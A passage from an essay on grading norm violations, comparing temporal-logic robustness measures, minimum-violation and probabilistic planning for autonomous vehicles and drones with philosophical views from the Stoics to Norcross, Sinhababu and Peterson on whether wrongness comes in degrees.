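A driver who speeds for one second and a driver who speeds for a million seconds both get 0111, as long as they eventually stop speeding. Tabuada and Neider explain why they distinguish only five cases. If a trace has a thousand separate failures and only their number matters, rearranging it so that all the failures come first shouldn't change its grade. But the truth of a formula built from G and F doesn't depend on how long a stretch of identical states lasts, so a thousand failures in a row must get the same grade as one. That leaves only the five cases in the table. The argument explains why the five values are natural for this part of LTL, but a judge sentencing the two drivers isn't limited to what G and F can express.

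The value of a conjunction is the lower of its parts' values, so the number of broken rules makes no difference either. Someone who breaks two rules once each gets the same value, 0111, as someone who breaks only one of them once. Tabuada and Neider accept this, and note that a designer who wants to count broken rules would need a different "and".

The grades also give odd results for single incidents. The rule "after any collision the car eventually stops", G(*collision* → F *stop*), has the value 0111 if it is violated but the driver either collides only finitely often or stops infinitely often. A driver who has one collision and never stops meets this condition because she collides only once. Her hit-and-run therefore gets the mildest grade of violation, and a thousand hit-and-runs would get the same grade.

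A further difficulty is that real drives end, while rLTL is defined over infinite traces. Mascle and colleagues adapt rLTL to a monitor that has seen only the beginning of a trace. Each of the four digits becomes 1 if every continuation would make it 1, 0 if every continuation would make it 0, and "?" otherwise. Their example is a drone that must remain stable throughout its mission. After a shaky take-off in bad weather, an LTL monitor reports a violation and gives no further information. The rLTL monitor outputs 0???, and once the drone steadies it outputs 0??1, which means that the drone has broken the rule but has not been unstable the whole time.

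For a rule of the form "always s", however, the monitor's output never changes after it reaches 0??1, because the two middle digits depend on the infinite future and no finite observation can settle them. A driver who speeds for one second in an hour therefore gets the same output as one who speeds for all but one second.

Mascle and colleagues tested their monitors on 97 formulas that represent common patterns in software specifications. Only 54 of them are monitorable under LTL, meaning that a definite verdict always remains possible. All 97 are monitorable under rLTL, but this requires only that the monitor could still settle one of the four digits. The result shows that graded monitors give more information than ordinary ones, but it does not show that they can grade the violations they detect.

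*ω-Regular Robustness* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) refines the five values into infinitely many. It considers traces with an opening part followed by one pattern that repeats forever. Each trace gets three scores, in order of importance: whether it satisfies the formula, how good the repeating pattern is, and how good the opening is. The pattern's score is roughly the number of steps that help satisfy the formula minus the number that hurt, all divided by the pattern's length. A trace with two initial failures now ranks above one with a hundred, and a trace that fails once every 2,000 steps ranks above one that fails once every three.

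The repeating pattern takes priority over the opening, however long the opening is. Suppose one driver speeds for her first million seconds, about eleven and a half days, and never again, while another speeds for one second in every million forever. Fisman and Sudit's order ranks the first driver higher. That is reasonable for an infinite trace, because the second driver's total eventually exceeds the first's. Over twenty years of continuous driving, though, the second driver speeds for between ten and eleven minutes, far less than the first.

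### Duties that survive a failure

McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues (2013), in *Specifying Robustness*, count failures too, but use the count to describe duties instead of traces. Their logic, RoCTL*, extends the branching-time logic CTL*, in which each state can have several possible futures. A special statement marks the states that an agent ought not to enter, and entering one is a failure. The logic then adds two operators:

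- *Obligatory* φ is true if φ holds on every future that contains no failures.
- *Robustly* φ is true if φ holds on the actual path and on every path that departs from it with at most one more failure. Such a path can leave the actual one at any step. The step itself may be a failure, but everything after it is faultless.

What is obligatory does not depend on what the agent goes on to do, so someone can have an obligation and fail to fulfil it without contradiction. Unlike LTL, RoCTL* can express such obligations, because its semantics also covers alternatives to the actual trace.

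The second operator handles duties that follow a failure. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Chisholm, in which you must help your neighbour, and you must warn him if and only if you are not going to help. If the rule about warning were merely obligatory, it would be empty, because you help in every faultless future. They therefore make the rule *robustly* obligatory, so that it also covers futures in which you have failed once.

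In another example, a cat must never go hungry, even if its owner forgets to fill the bowl once. In the logic, this duty creates a stricter everyday duty to try to fill the bowl every hour, because the owner might forget the next time. Writing "robustly" twice covers two further failures, and so on.

The resulting scale shows how many failures there can be while a duty still applies. The duty to help your neighbour applies only to futures with no failures, while the duty to warn him also applies to futures with one. This is useful to know, but it does not measure how bad each failure was. If the designer has marked both states as forbidden, an owner who forgets to fill the bowl and an owner who fills it with poison have each failed once.

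Somebody has to place those marks, but the obligation operator then needs no new logic, because McCabe-Dansted and colleagues prove that every RoCTL* formula has an equivalent in plain CTL*, though it can be enormously longer. The normative content is in the labels on the states. In their models, every state also has a faultless future, which excludes situations where an agent cannot avoid breaking some rule.

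### The cheapest way to break the rules

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a conflict between two driving rules in Singapore. One handbook tells drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly in a narrow lane beside such a line, a self-driving car has to break one of these rules or stay where it is.

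Minimum-violation planning looks for the trace that reaches the goal and breaks the rules least. It needs a violation metric, a function that assigns zero to a trace that keeps a rule and a larger positive number the more the trace breaks the rule. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) define a trace's "level of unsafety" as the smallest amount of time one has to delete from the trace so that the rest keeps the rule, multiplied by the rule's priority.

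To compute the level of unsafety, they turn each rule into an automaton, which would normally reject a trace that breaks the rule. They add weighted transitions that let the automaton continue, so that the lowest total weight of any run on the trace equals its level of unsafety. A shortest-path search then finds the best trace. The designer can also arrange the rules in levels and compare traces in lexicographic order. Travel time is used only to choose between traces that break the rules equally.

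Suppose the car has two routes past the parked vehicle. It can cross the white line and keep its distance, which puts it over the line for two states of the planner's road map, each lasting two seconds. Or it can stay in its lane, which brings it too close to the parked vehicle for three states, each lasting one second. Both rules are on the same level.

| Cost | Cross the line | Squeeze past | Cheaper route |
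|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states to delete | 2 | 3 | Cross the line |
| Seconds to delete | 4 | 3 | Squeeze past |
| Seconds, with the gap weighted double | 4 | 6 | Cross the line |

Engineers have used both basic measures. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report that an earlier method by Tumova and others counted states, while Reyes Castro and colleagues measure time. A third measure adds the time in forbidden states to the number of forbidden transitions, so that an instantaneous offence still counts. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the approach to rules in STL.

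These planners have one clear advantage over those that maximise STL robustness. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a car maximising the robustness of "avoid collisions" may drive off the road to get further away from other vehicles. Under a violation metric, avoiding a collision by one metre or by ten counts as zero violation, so the car cannot reduce its violation by breaking one rule to exceed what another requires.

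The planner's weakness is that it compares only paths that end at the goal. In the example that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues work through, avoiding collisions ranks above every other rule. Yet if every path to the goal involved a collision, the planner would choose the one with the least time in collision, when the car ought to stop and give up the trip. Time is also a poor measure of how serious a collision is, since a car that hits a cyclist at speed may be in contact with him for less time than one that scrapes along his handlebars.

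Partial-satisfaction planning removes the first problem by making goals optional. Each goal has a value and each action a cost, and the planner looks for the best balance between them, abandoning goals that cost too much to reach. A delivery robot whose battery won't last for ten parcels might deliver nine and skip the least important one. The method assumes that the nine deliveries still have value without the tenth, as parcel deliveries usually do.

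### Debts and bridges

Meeting most of a requirement provides most of its value for some duties but not for others. Someone who owes £100 and repays £99 has met most of the debt. The lender can spend the £99, and one more pound will pay off the rest. A contractor who builds nine tenths of a bridge may have done nothing for the people who wanted to cross the river. A duty is divisible if each part of the performance is worth roughly its share of the whole, and indivisible if the parts are worth little until all of them are in place.

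Suppose a borrower has to pay ten instalments of £10 and a contractor has to build ten spans, one a month, and each misses the last. We can write both duties as "always, if a part is due, it is done". Deleting one month from either trace leaves a trace that satisfies the rule, so a planner that counts deleted states gives each a violation score of 1. In rLTL, if neither misses anything else, both get 0111. We can also write both duties as "eventually, the whole is complete". Tabuada and Neider observe that there is only one way to violate "eventually p", so the formula can only have the value 1111 or 0000, and both get 0000. Either way, the borrower and the contractor receive the same grade, because the grade depends on the formula, which does not include what the parts are worth.

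Defenders of graded satisfaction can reply that the debt and the bridge don't need the same formula. The designer can measure the debt by the sum outstanding and write the duty to build the bridge as "eventually, the bridge is open". It is then an advantage that "eventually" has only two values, because an unfinished bridge earns no credit. Designers normally choose a measure to fit the duty, since planners already let them choose between states and seconds, set weights and rank the rules.

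The reply works, but to choose the right measure, the designer must already know what the duty is for and how much each part is worth. The number then only records that judgement, much as the LTL formulas for the Privacy Act recorded what three people had worked out by reading the Act. The reply also gives up rLTL's main attraction, which was grading violations from the formula alone.

The designer also cannot make the choice once for each type of duty. If the lender needed exactly £100 by Friday to redeem his tools from a pawnbroker, £99 may be as useless to him as nine spans of a bridge. The contract and the borrower's trace are the same as before, so to grade the two cases differently, the measure would have to include the lender's circumstances, which the borrower may not know.

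The fraction of the requirement left unmet can still be useful when it is a poor measure of the harm. A court that orders the contractor to finish the bridge needs to know that one span is missing, even if the town is no better off than if he had never started.

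## Measuring compliance by the probability of satisfaction

A driver can make a collision more or less likely by choosing her speed and watching the road, but she cannot choose whether a child will run out in front of her car. Robustness degrees and violation metrics apply to one trace at a time, whereas a probability of satisfaction applies to her way of driving, over all the traces it could produce.

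### The policy most likely to comply

A Markov decision process models an agent whose actions have uncertain results. It lists the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. On a wet road, for example, braking before a crossing might stop the car in time with probability 0.9 and leave it on the crossing with probability 0.1. A policy assigns an action to each state. Once the agent has a policy, only chance determines which trace it produces. The policy's probability of satisfying an LTL formula is the total probability of the traces on which the formula is true.

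The standard aim is to find the policy that maximizes this probability. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn from rewards. They translate the formula into an automaton that follows the trace, and reward the agent when the automaton reaches states it must keep visiting for the formula to be true. They argue that, because the agent gets no other reward, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) proves a similar result for an agent that values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

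Maximising the probability of satisfaction can conflict with maximising average robustness. Suppose one policy always has a robustness of +1 for the speed limit, while another has +10 in nine drives out of ten and −5 in the other. The second policy has the higher average, +8.5, but it breaks the limit in a tenth of its drives. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives conditions under which the two aims agree, for formulas that require something to happen before a deadline.

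The case for using probabilities is that many duties concern risk. Someone who overtakes on a blind bend has driven carelessly even if the road turns out to be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* begins with an example from Frank Jackson, in which a doctor is treating a man for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which. It seems clear that she ought to prescribe A, although she knows that one of the others would turn out better. If her duty were to bring about the best result, prescribing A would almost certainly violate it.

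Probabilities of satisfaction agree with the intuitive answer. If the formula is "the treatment never kills John", B and C each satisfy it with a probability of one half, and A with a probability close to one. Probabilities also avoid the problem of units, since a 2% risk of speeding stays the same whether the designer measures speed in km/h or m/s. They also apply to duties without a natural measure of deviation, such as stopping after a collision.

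### Risk, seriousness and strength

A number between 0 and 1 that somebody attaches to a norm could measure any of three things:

- the risk of violation, or how likely an agent is to break the norm under a given policy
- the seriousness of a violation, or how wrong it was to break the norm in that way
- the strength of the norm, or how much it counts when it conflicts with another norm.

The probability of satisfaction measures only how likely a violation is, not how severe it would be. The chance of hitting a pedestrian can be 2% whether the collision would bruise him or kill him. After the collision, the probability that the driver has hit him is 1 in both cases, so a court can't use it to tell the cases apart.

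Dellunde and Godo (2008), in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, assign degrees to norms themselves. Every statement of the form "it is obligatory that p" is still either true or false in their logics, but they add operators that give such statements a degree. One of these operators expresses preference. In their example, a company owes its premium customers a discount but prohibits discounts on special orders, and John is a premium customer who has placed a special order. If the norm about special orders has the higher degree, it prevails and John gets no discount. The degree determines which norm the company should follow, and would be the same if the company ignored both. Dellunde and Godo trace the idea that obligations come in degrees to the philosopher W. D. Ross.

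Their other operator expresses probability, and their example shows how easily these quantities can be confused. A person with disabilities is choosing between two supermarkets and wants to know how likely each is to provide an accessible entrance, and how likely its customers are to leave the reserved parking places free. Dellunde and Godo represent this as the probability of the statement that these things are obligatory. By their definition, however, that is the probability that the obligation holds, not that anybody fulfils it. If the law certainly requires people to leave the places free, the requirement has degree 1 even at a supermarket where other drivers always fill them.

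### A risk of injury and a risk of bad parking

Suppose a delivery van can follow one of two policies. The first has a 1% risk of injuring someone, the second has a 10% risk of parking over a line, and both are otherwise faultless. Their probabilities of satisfying "never injure anyone and never park over a line" are 99% and 90%, so a planner that maximises this probability will choose the policy that risks injury.

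*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), which uses LTL to represent moral and social norms, notes that early work on maximising the probability of satisfaction did not consider conflicting specifications. One solution, in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023), is to give each trace a dissatisfaction score reflecting the objectives' priorities and choose the policy with the lowest expected score. If injuring someone scored 100 and parking over a line scored 1, the van's policies would have expected scores of 1 and 0.1, and it would risk the bad parking. This gives the right answer because the scores represent seriousness, not because the probabilities have changed, and someone has to supply those scores.

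### Long runs and first offences

Even for a single norm, small risks accumulate over the steps. If a policy has a 0.001 risk of violation at each step, independently of earlier steps, its probability of complying for 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. LTL formulas describe infinite traces, and over an infinite trace the probability of never violating the norm is zero for any fixed risk per step.

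| Risk per step | Probability of compliance over 1,000 steps | Probability of compliance for ever | Average wait for the first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0 | 10,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0 | 1,000 steps |
| 0.5 | Practically 0 | 0 | 2 steps |

A planner that maximises the probability of "always slow" over an endless run therefore ranks the most careful of these policies the same as the most reckless. A different measure, the frequency of violations, would distinguish them.

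A violation immediately produces the same tie. If a driver reaches 53 in the first minute, "always slow" is false of her drive, and the probability of satisfying it is zero whether she then slows down or accelerates to 90. Hasanbeig and colleagues assign probability zero to automaton states from which the formula can no longer come true, and they end a training episode when the agent reaches one. The agent therefore gets no practice in behaving well after a violation. For the same reason, a contrary-to-duty clause that applies only after the formula has failed makes no difference to the agent's choices.

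Hasanbeig and colleagues offer a way to rank policies when none can satisfy the formula. Their automaton may have several sets of states that it must keep visiting, and they count a policy as closer to satisfaction if its traces visit more of these sets. This helps when a robot must patrol four rooms but can reach only three. But "always slow" needs only one such set, so the policies that break the limit remain tied.

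*Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) does better by changing the measure when the probability of satisfaction is zero. Its planner then minimises an average violation cost, which is in effect a violation metric. Such a planner could choose 53 over 90 if the designer gave it a suitable cost.

A simpler repair is to ignore the past and calculate the probability that the driver will be slow from now on. This works for the speed limit, because what she has to do next doesn't depend on her earlier speeding. It doesn't work in general. For example, a driver has to stop after a collision, but a planner that has no record of the collision can't account for that duty.

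### Putting the threshold in the norm

Absolute duties are hard to apply to risks. As Barrington (2023) points out in *Absolutist AI*, a duty not to kill does not specify how much risk of killing is permissible. If it forbids only actions that are certain to kill, it permits far too much, and if it forbids any risk, it rules out even driving to the supermarket. Smith and Jackson (2006) also raise this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. According to *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), a common suggestion is to forbid an action only when its probability of breaking a law exceeds some limit.

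In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) write limits on probability into the obligations themselves. They use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas can state that the probability of an event is above or below a given value. Such a formula is either true or false of a policy. They place these formulas inside a deontic operator, under which an agent ought to ensure something if every policy that maximises the agent's expected utility ensures it.

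Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. It receives 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else, so the shortest route earns the most points. That route goes over a children's playground, which the designers want the drone to avoid with probability at least 0.75.

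Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first check whether the drone's rewards already give it this obligation. Their software finds the best-rewarded policy, removes every action outside it, and tests whether what remains satisfies the PCTL formula, which gives a yes-or-no answer. On a much larger 50,000-state model of a cart balancing a pole, the check took less than half a minute for the obligations whose times they report.

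If the answer is no, they adjust the policy in small steps. While the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, each step changes the policy in the direction that raises that probability fastest. Once it is above 0.75, the steps raise expected utility instead. The resulting policy avoids the playground with a probability of about 0.75 and has a utility of almost 120, compared with 142 for the policy that ignores the playground. Averaging the two directions at every step gives a probability of almost 1 and a utility just below 110.

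Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the threshold of 0.75 only for the experiment, and say that in practice it should come from a risk analysis. Still, the result shows how a threshold affects a controller's incentives. The drone could have avoided the playground with probability 0.998, or one failure in 500 flights. Instead it fails in about one flight in four, because the obligation doesn't reward it for being safer than required and it loses points by taking the detour.

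Separate thresholds can solve the delivery van's problem. The designer can limit the risk of injury to 0.1% and the risk of bad parking to 20%, which rules out the policy with the 1% risk of injury. PCTL can also limit the number of steps a requirement covers. A policy with a fixed risk of collision per step can meet the requirement "no collision in the next 1,000 steps, with probability at least 95%" if that risk is at most about 1 in 19,500. The requirement covers only the steps that follow the present state, so it continues to apply after a collision.

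Follow-up work has concentrated on finding good policies under such constraints. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) change a policy one action at a time, keeping a change only if it increases utility and the action still meets the threshold. They prove that this leads to a policy that no single permitted change can improve, though a better one may exist. To avoid getting stuck at such a policy, they then let the algorithm make some random changes. On the harder of two problems in a six-state model, the algorithm reached the best policy in at most 42 runs out of 100.

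Their algorithm still has the tie between actions after a violation. In that problem, a robot has to avoid a hazard until it reaches its goal. Once it enters the hazard, it can no longer satisfy the formula, so the algorithm allows every action and chooses whichever earns the most reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid the tie in a test where the wind blows the drone north, towards the playground. They verify that the drone then ought to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6. This duty comes from the drone's rewards, which still rank its actions after the original duty has failed.

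Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, defines obligations by expected value instead. An agent ought to take the available action with the highest expected "deontic value", which depends on how desirable and how likely the outcomes are. Like the dissatisfaction scores, this approach accounts for seriousness and requires someone to say how desirable each outcome is.

### Keeping the risk below 5%

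"Keep the risk of a collision below 5%" is a new norm, which a driver complies with at a risk of 4.9% and violates at 5.1%. The probability measures the quantity that the norm regulates, as a speedometer measures speed, but violation is still a yes-or-no matter.

The new norm also differs from the original. A driver whose policy has a 20% risk breaks the new norm even if she hits nobody, and a driver whose policy has a 1% risk keeps it even if she hits someone. If it replaces the rule against hitting people, the careful driver's collision violates nothing, so no violation triggers the duty to stop. If it supplements that rule, we still need to explain what it means to break the original.

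Someone must also decide whether the 5% limit applies to each trip or to a series of trips. Barrington points out that an agent can split a forbidden risk into a series of smaller ones that a threshold would permit. A driver who makes twenty trips, each with a 4.9% risk of collision, obeys a limit of 5% per trip but has about a 63% chance of at least one collision. He suggests allowing less risk to an agent that has already taken some. He also objects to treating small probabilities as zero, since an agent that did so would not care whether a slight risk threatened one life or a billion. He would instead multiply the risk by the weight of the duty violated and round the result, so that a slight risk to a billion lives still counts.

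Finally, we would also have to grade violations of the new norm. A driver with a 6% risk and a driver with a 60% risk both violate it. We could rank them by how far they exceed 5%, but that again measures deviation, now in percentage points rather than km/h.

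## The case for treating violation as all or nothing

Graded measures can distinguish the driver at 53 from the driver at 90. An older view holds that the two should be treated the same on the question of whether they broke the limit. Both did, just as a passenger who arrives a minute late and one who arrives an hour late have both missed the train.

### One added proposition

Anderson built this view into his 1958 definition of obligation. He wanted to reduce deontic logic to the ordinary logic of necessity and possibility, with one extra proposition that stands for a sanction. As Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, summarises it, an act is obligatory if omitting it entails the sanction, and forbidden if committing it does. If □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly" and V is the extra proposition, the definitions are:

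- p is obligatory: □(¬p → V). Whenever p is false, V is true.
- p is forbidden: □(p → V). Whenever p is true, V is true.
- p is permitted: ◇(p ∧ ¬V). It is possible for p to be true without V.

These definitions remain consistent when a norm is broken. If being slow is obligatory and the driver does 90, then V follows, and all three statements are true together. Governatori got a contradiction in this case because he had written the prohibition as "never". The definitions also handle permissions. An ambulance crew may speed in an emergency if there is a possible drive on which it does so and V is false, whether or not it actually speeds.

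V has to be avoidable, because if it were true whatever anyone did, everything would be obligatory and nothing permitted. The definition also makes logical truths obligatory, which is the problem McNamara raised for standard deontic logic. The negation of a logical truth is a contradiction, and "if this contradiction, then V" is always true because a contradiction never is. Anderson avoided this in 1967 by switching to relevant implication, which requires a connection between the "if" part and the "then" part (Lokhorst 2008, *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*). A contradiction about somebody's speed has no such connection with V.

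The meaning of V is less clear. Lobovikov's *A New (Non-Andersonian) Attitude* describes it as a negative consequence for the person who has violated the norm. But some speeding drivers are never fined, so if V means a fine, speeding does not necessarily bring about V, and the speed limit is not an obligation for anybody. Lokhorst's gloss, "the violation" or "the bad thing", avoids this result. But the definition then explains obligation in terms of violation, which is itself a normative idea. That matters to a philosopher who wants to reduce obligation to something non-normative, but not much to an engineer who only wants a marker for violations.

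On either reading, V is true or false. Fines can vary in size, but the definition depends only on whether V holds. V is true of both the driver at 53 and the driver at 90, and also running a red light would not make it more true of either.

### A furlong from Canopus

The Stoics went further and claimed that all wrongs are equal. Diogenes Laertius's collection of philosophers' lives, *Vitae philosophorum* (ed. Hicks, 1925), attributes this claim to Zeno, Chrysippus and Persaeus and gives two arguments for it. The first is that no truth is truer than another and no falsehood more false, so no wrong is more wrong than another. The second is that a man a hundred furlongs from the town of Canopus and a man one furlong away are equally not in Canopus.

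The more famous image, from Cicero, is the drowning man. Sententiae Antiquae's *Drowning and a Puppy's First Sight* (2019) translates the passage, in which someone just below the surface can breathe no better than someone at the bottom, and a puppy about to open its eyes sees no more than a newborn one. These images are about people rather than acts. They illustrate the claim that someone who has made progress towards virtue is as miserable as someone who has made none. But they would easily extend to a driver at 51.

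Cicero gave a reason as well as the images, and The Stand-Up Philosophers' *Stoic Paradoxes* quotes it. He argued that a pilot who capsizes a ship is equally ignorant whether it carries gold or straw. In his view, guilt consists in overstepping the mark, and because overstepping is always the same thing, guilt cannot be greater in one case than in another.

Cicero also argues against the Stoics in *De Finibus*. If they were right, he says, progress in virtue would be useless, and Plato, who had not attained wisdom, would have been as blind as the tyrant Phalaris. His best reply is to another of their comparisons. If none of a group of lyres is in tune, it is equally true of each that it is out of tune, but it does not follow that they are all out of tune to the same extent. Some Stoics also rejected the doctrine, including Heraclides of Tarsus and Athenodorus, whom Diogenes names in the next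 lines, reproduced in Stoic Breviary's *The Death of Marcus Aurelius* (2025).

The lyres separate two theses that the Stoics ran together:

- **The strong thesis:** no wrong is worse than another.
- **The weak thesis:** an act is either wrong or not wrong, but some wrong acts are more serious than others.

The Stoic images support only the weak thesis. Neither traveller is in Canopus, but one is a few minutes away. The drowning man comes closer to supporting the strong thesis, because being near the surface does him no good while he is still under water. But we can apply this to wrongs only if we already assume that nothing about a wrong matters except that it is wrong.

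The argument from truth fails in a similar way. "She exceeded the limit by 3" and "she exceeded the limit by 40" can be equally true and still describe offences that deserve different fines. So we can grade wrongs without accepting the "shades of *false*" in Tabuada and Neider's logic.

The weak thesis is also close to commonsense morality, which, according to *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (Hurka 2019), counts both murder and breaking a promise as wrong but murder as more seriously wrong. A person who commits the more serious wrong should feel more guilt and, other things being equal, deserves more blame and possibly more punishment. The weak thesis is the one worth defending. The strong thesis would give both speeding drivers the same fine, and it has few defenders today.

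### What a yes-or-no verdict is for

Even if wrongs differ in seriousness, one reason to keep a yes-or-no category of violation is that it determines whether anybody owes anything. Under a 50 km/h limit, a driver at 51 may owe a fine, while a driver at 49 owes nothing. Going from 51 to 53 can only change the size of the fine. Apologies and blame also come in degrees, but only someone who has done something wrong owes an apology or deserves blame.

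A score without a dividing line cannot separate violation from compliance. Drivers with robustness scores of +10 and +2 are further apart than drivers with +1 and −1, yet the driver at +2 has no reason to apologise for not reaching +10. Defenders of robustness can rightly reply that the sign of the score provides the dividing line. But the sign then marks violation just as V does, and for any score other than zero it has only two values.

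Treating violation as all or nothing also helps an agent know when to stop weighing benefits against risks. A driver who is late for dinner could calculate on every street whether the seconds saved by driving at 53 are worth the slight extra danger. If she treats the limit as binding, she doesn't make the calculation, because saving a few seconds is not the kind of reason that could justify breaking it.

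V is less useful when an agent has to break some rule whatever she does, or has already broken one, because V does not show which violation is worse. Norms also have exceptions, so "do not kill" becomes "do not kill, unless …", and the longer the list of exceptions, the harder the norm is to apply. Still, it is easier for an ambulance driver to check whether she is on an emergency call than to weigh everything for and against speeding.

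### Nine per cent and ten per cent

In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross argues that morality should not, at its most basic level, divide acts into right and wrong. He addresses people who already accept consequentialism, the view that the value of an act depends on its consequences. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, have usually said that an act is right if it does as much good as any alternative, and wrong otherwise. Norcross thinks they should say only which acts are better than others, and by how much.

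Suppose people have a duty to give 10% of their income to charity. For equal incomes, going from 9% to 10% does about as much good as going from 11% to 12%, but only the first step meets the duty. If meeting it is morally important, that must be able to outweigh at least a small difference in the good done. Norcross tests this with two donors who each have a duty to give $10,000. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. If we can persuade only one of them to give the larger amount, the importance of meeting the duty is a reason to choose Smith, whose larger gift would meet his. But persuading Jones raises a dollar more, and Norcross says that no utilitarian would think Smith the more important case.

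He adds that any threshold is arbitrary, including the traditional one at the best available act. We give medals to the first three runners in a race, but we could have honoured them equally or drawn the line somewhere else.

In *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, Sinhababu (2018) reports the philosopher Gerald Lang's objection that a persuader's preferences do not reveal the moral value of the donors' options. Sinhababu agrees with Lang, although he shares much of Norcross's outlook. More basically, the argument works only for someone who thinks that only consequences matter. Norcross concedes that the properties that matter in other moral theories, such as being a lie or the killing of an innocent person, do not usually come in degrees. Keeping a promise differs from breaking it, however similar the two acts are in other ways.

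Speeding is partly a matter of degree and partly all or nothing. Danger rises gradually as a car passes the limit of 50, so someone who cares only about danger has no reason to treat 50 as special. But a driver at 51 is breaking a rule that other drivers rely on, and a driver at 49 is not. Anyone who thinks this matters in itself can reject the first premise of Norcross's argument.

Norcross also gives utilitarians a reason not to explain V in terms of sanctions. If "wrong" means that we ought to punish the agent, the definition is circular, since "ought" is part of what it has to explain. If it means that punishing the agent would do the most good, innocent people can count as wrongdoers. His example is Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Punishing her as a scapegoat would do slightly more good than leaving her alone, so the definition absurdly implies that she has done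 something wrong.

On Norcross's view, then, V does not record a basic moral fact. He does not recommend that everyone stop using it, because a society that believes in a sharp line between right and wrong may be happier than one that doesn't. A society could even choose where to put the line by comparing the results of different placements. V would then be roughly like a speed limit, which somebody chose because drivers need one. A court or a controller could keep using a two-valued V as long as it was useful.

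### Worse ways to miss a film

Sinhababu keeps right and wrong but argues that both come in degrees. In his main example, Betsy has promised to see a documentary about Stalin's purges with her friend Daniel, but she doesn't feel up to it, so she texts him that she isn't coming and plays video games. This is wrong, but she could have done worse by burgling his house while he was out, or by keeping her promise and blowing up the cinema. The moral difference between going to the film and staying at home is tiny compared with the difference between staying at home and mass murder. Sinhababu concludes that sorting all these options into "right" and "wrong" leaves out most of what we think about them.

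Rob Lawlor objected to Norcross that a property that comes in degrees can determine one that does not. The length of a long jump is a matter of degree, but winning is not, and an athlete who wins by a metre is no more the winner than one who wins by a centimetre. Sinhababu accepts that a scale can easily yield a yes-or-no property if we choose a cutoff, but argues that it is hard to get a scale out of a yes-or-no property. For example, stealing a child's favourite toy is worse than stealing one she has forgotten about, but neither act is more of a theft than the other, so being a theft cannot explain why one is worse.

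He finds a similar argument in Hume, who was attacking the view that vice consists in disagreement with moral truth. Hume argued that such disagreement has no degrees, so the view would make all vices equal, and he thought this was enough to reject it. The Stoics had made much the same inference but accepted the conclusion.

The argument is convincing against the strong thesis, and against any theory that has V but no measure of seriousness. To defeat the weak thesis, it needs the further premise that Betsy's options differ in how wrong they are, rather than in how serious a wrong each would be. Sinhababu says the alternative is to treat all her wrong options as equally wrong, which he finds implausible. But the weak thesis lets us say that staying at home and blowing up the cinema are both wrong, and that the second is far more serious. We would still need to explain why it is more serious,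 but the explanation does not have to come from V.

Sinhababu could reply that one scale is simpler than a category plus a scale, since "wrong" could be a cutoff on it. He suggests that "right" works like "tall". A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. Similarly, someone who gives away 40% of his income acts rightly by most people's standards. But if he could easily give 50%, we may be tempted to say that only 50% would be right.

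If "wrong" works in this way, V becomes a cutoff that can move depending on what is being compared. That may suit charity, but not a norm that is in force. A driver doing 60 while everyone around her does 80 may look slow, but she has still broken a limit of 50. A cutoff can therefore stand in for V only if it stays where the norm sets it.

Sinhababu also denies that yes-or-no verdicts are better guides to action. When Aaron asks how to get to the airport, his friend Mohua tells him that the subway is best, a taxi is fine, walking is bad and stealing a car is terrible. If she had to recommend one option and reject the others, she would be treating the taxi like the theft. This is a good reason not to rely on V alone. However, a ranking alone does not show that walking is bad because Aaron might miss his flight, whereas stealing a car would wrong its owner. Mohua can follow the weak thesis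 by ruling out the theft and ranking the other three options.

### A bit right and a bit wrong

In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson points out that murder can be more wrong than speeding even if every act is either right or wrong. His own claim, the gradualist hypothesis, is that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong, rather than entirely one or the other. He suggests that some abortions may be like this.

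The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that we have, and ought to have, moral concepts such as "somewhat right" and "a bit wrong". Peterson supports this with data about how people use such phrases, assuming that use is a guide to meaning. The second is that some acts fit these descriptions. He acknowledges that this needs separate support, since we can have a concept, such as that of a unicorn, that nothing fits. He also denies that the hypothesis follows from the fact that good and bad come in degrees.

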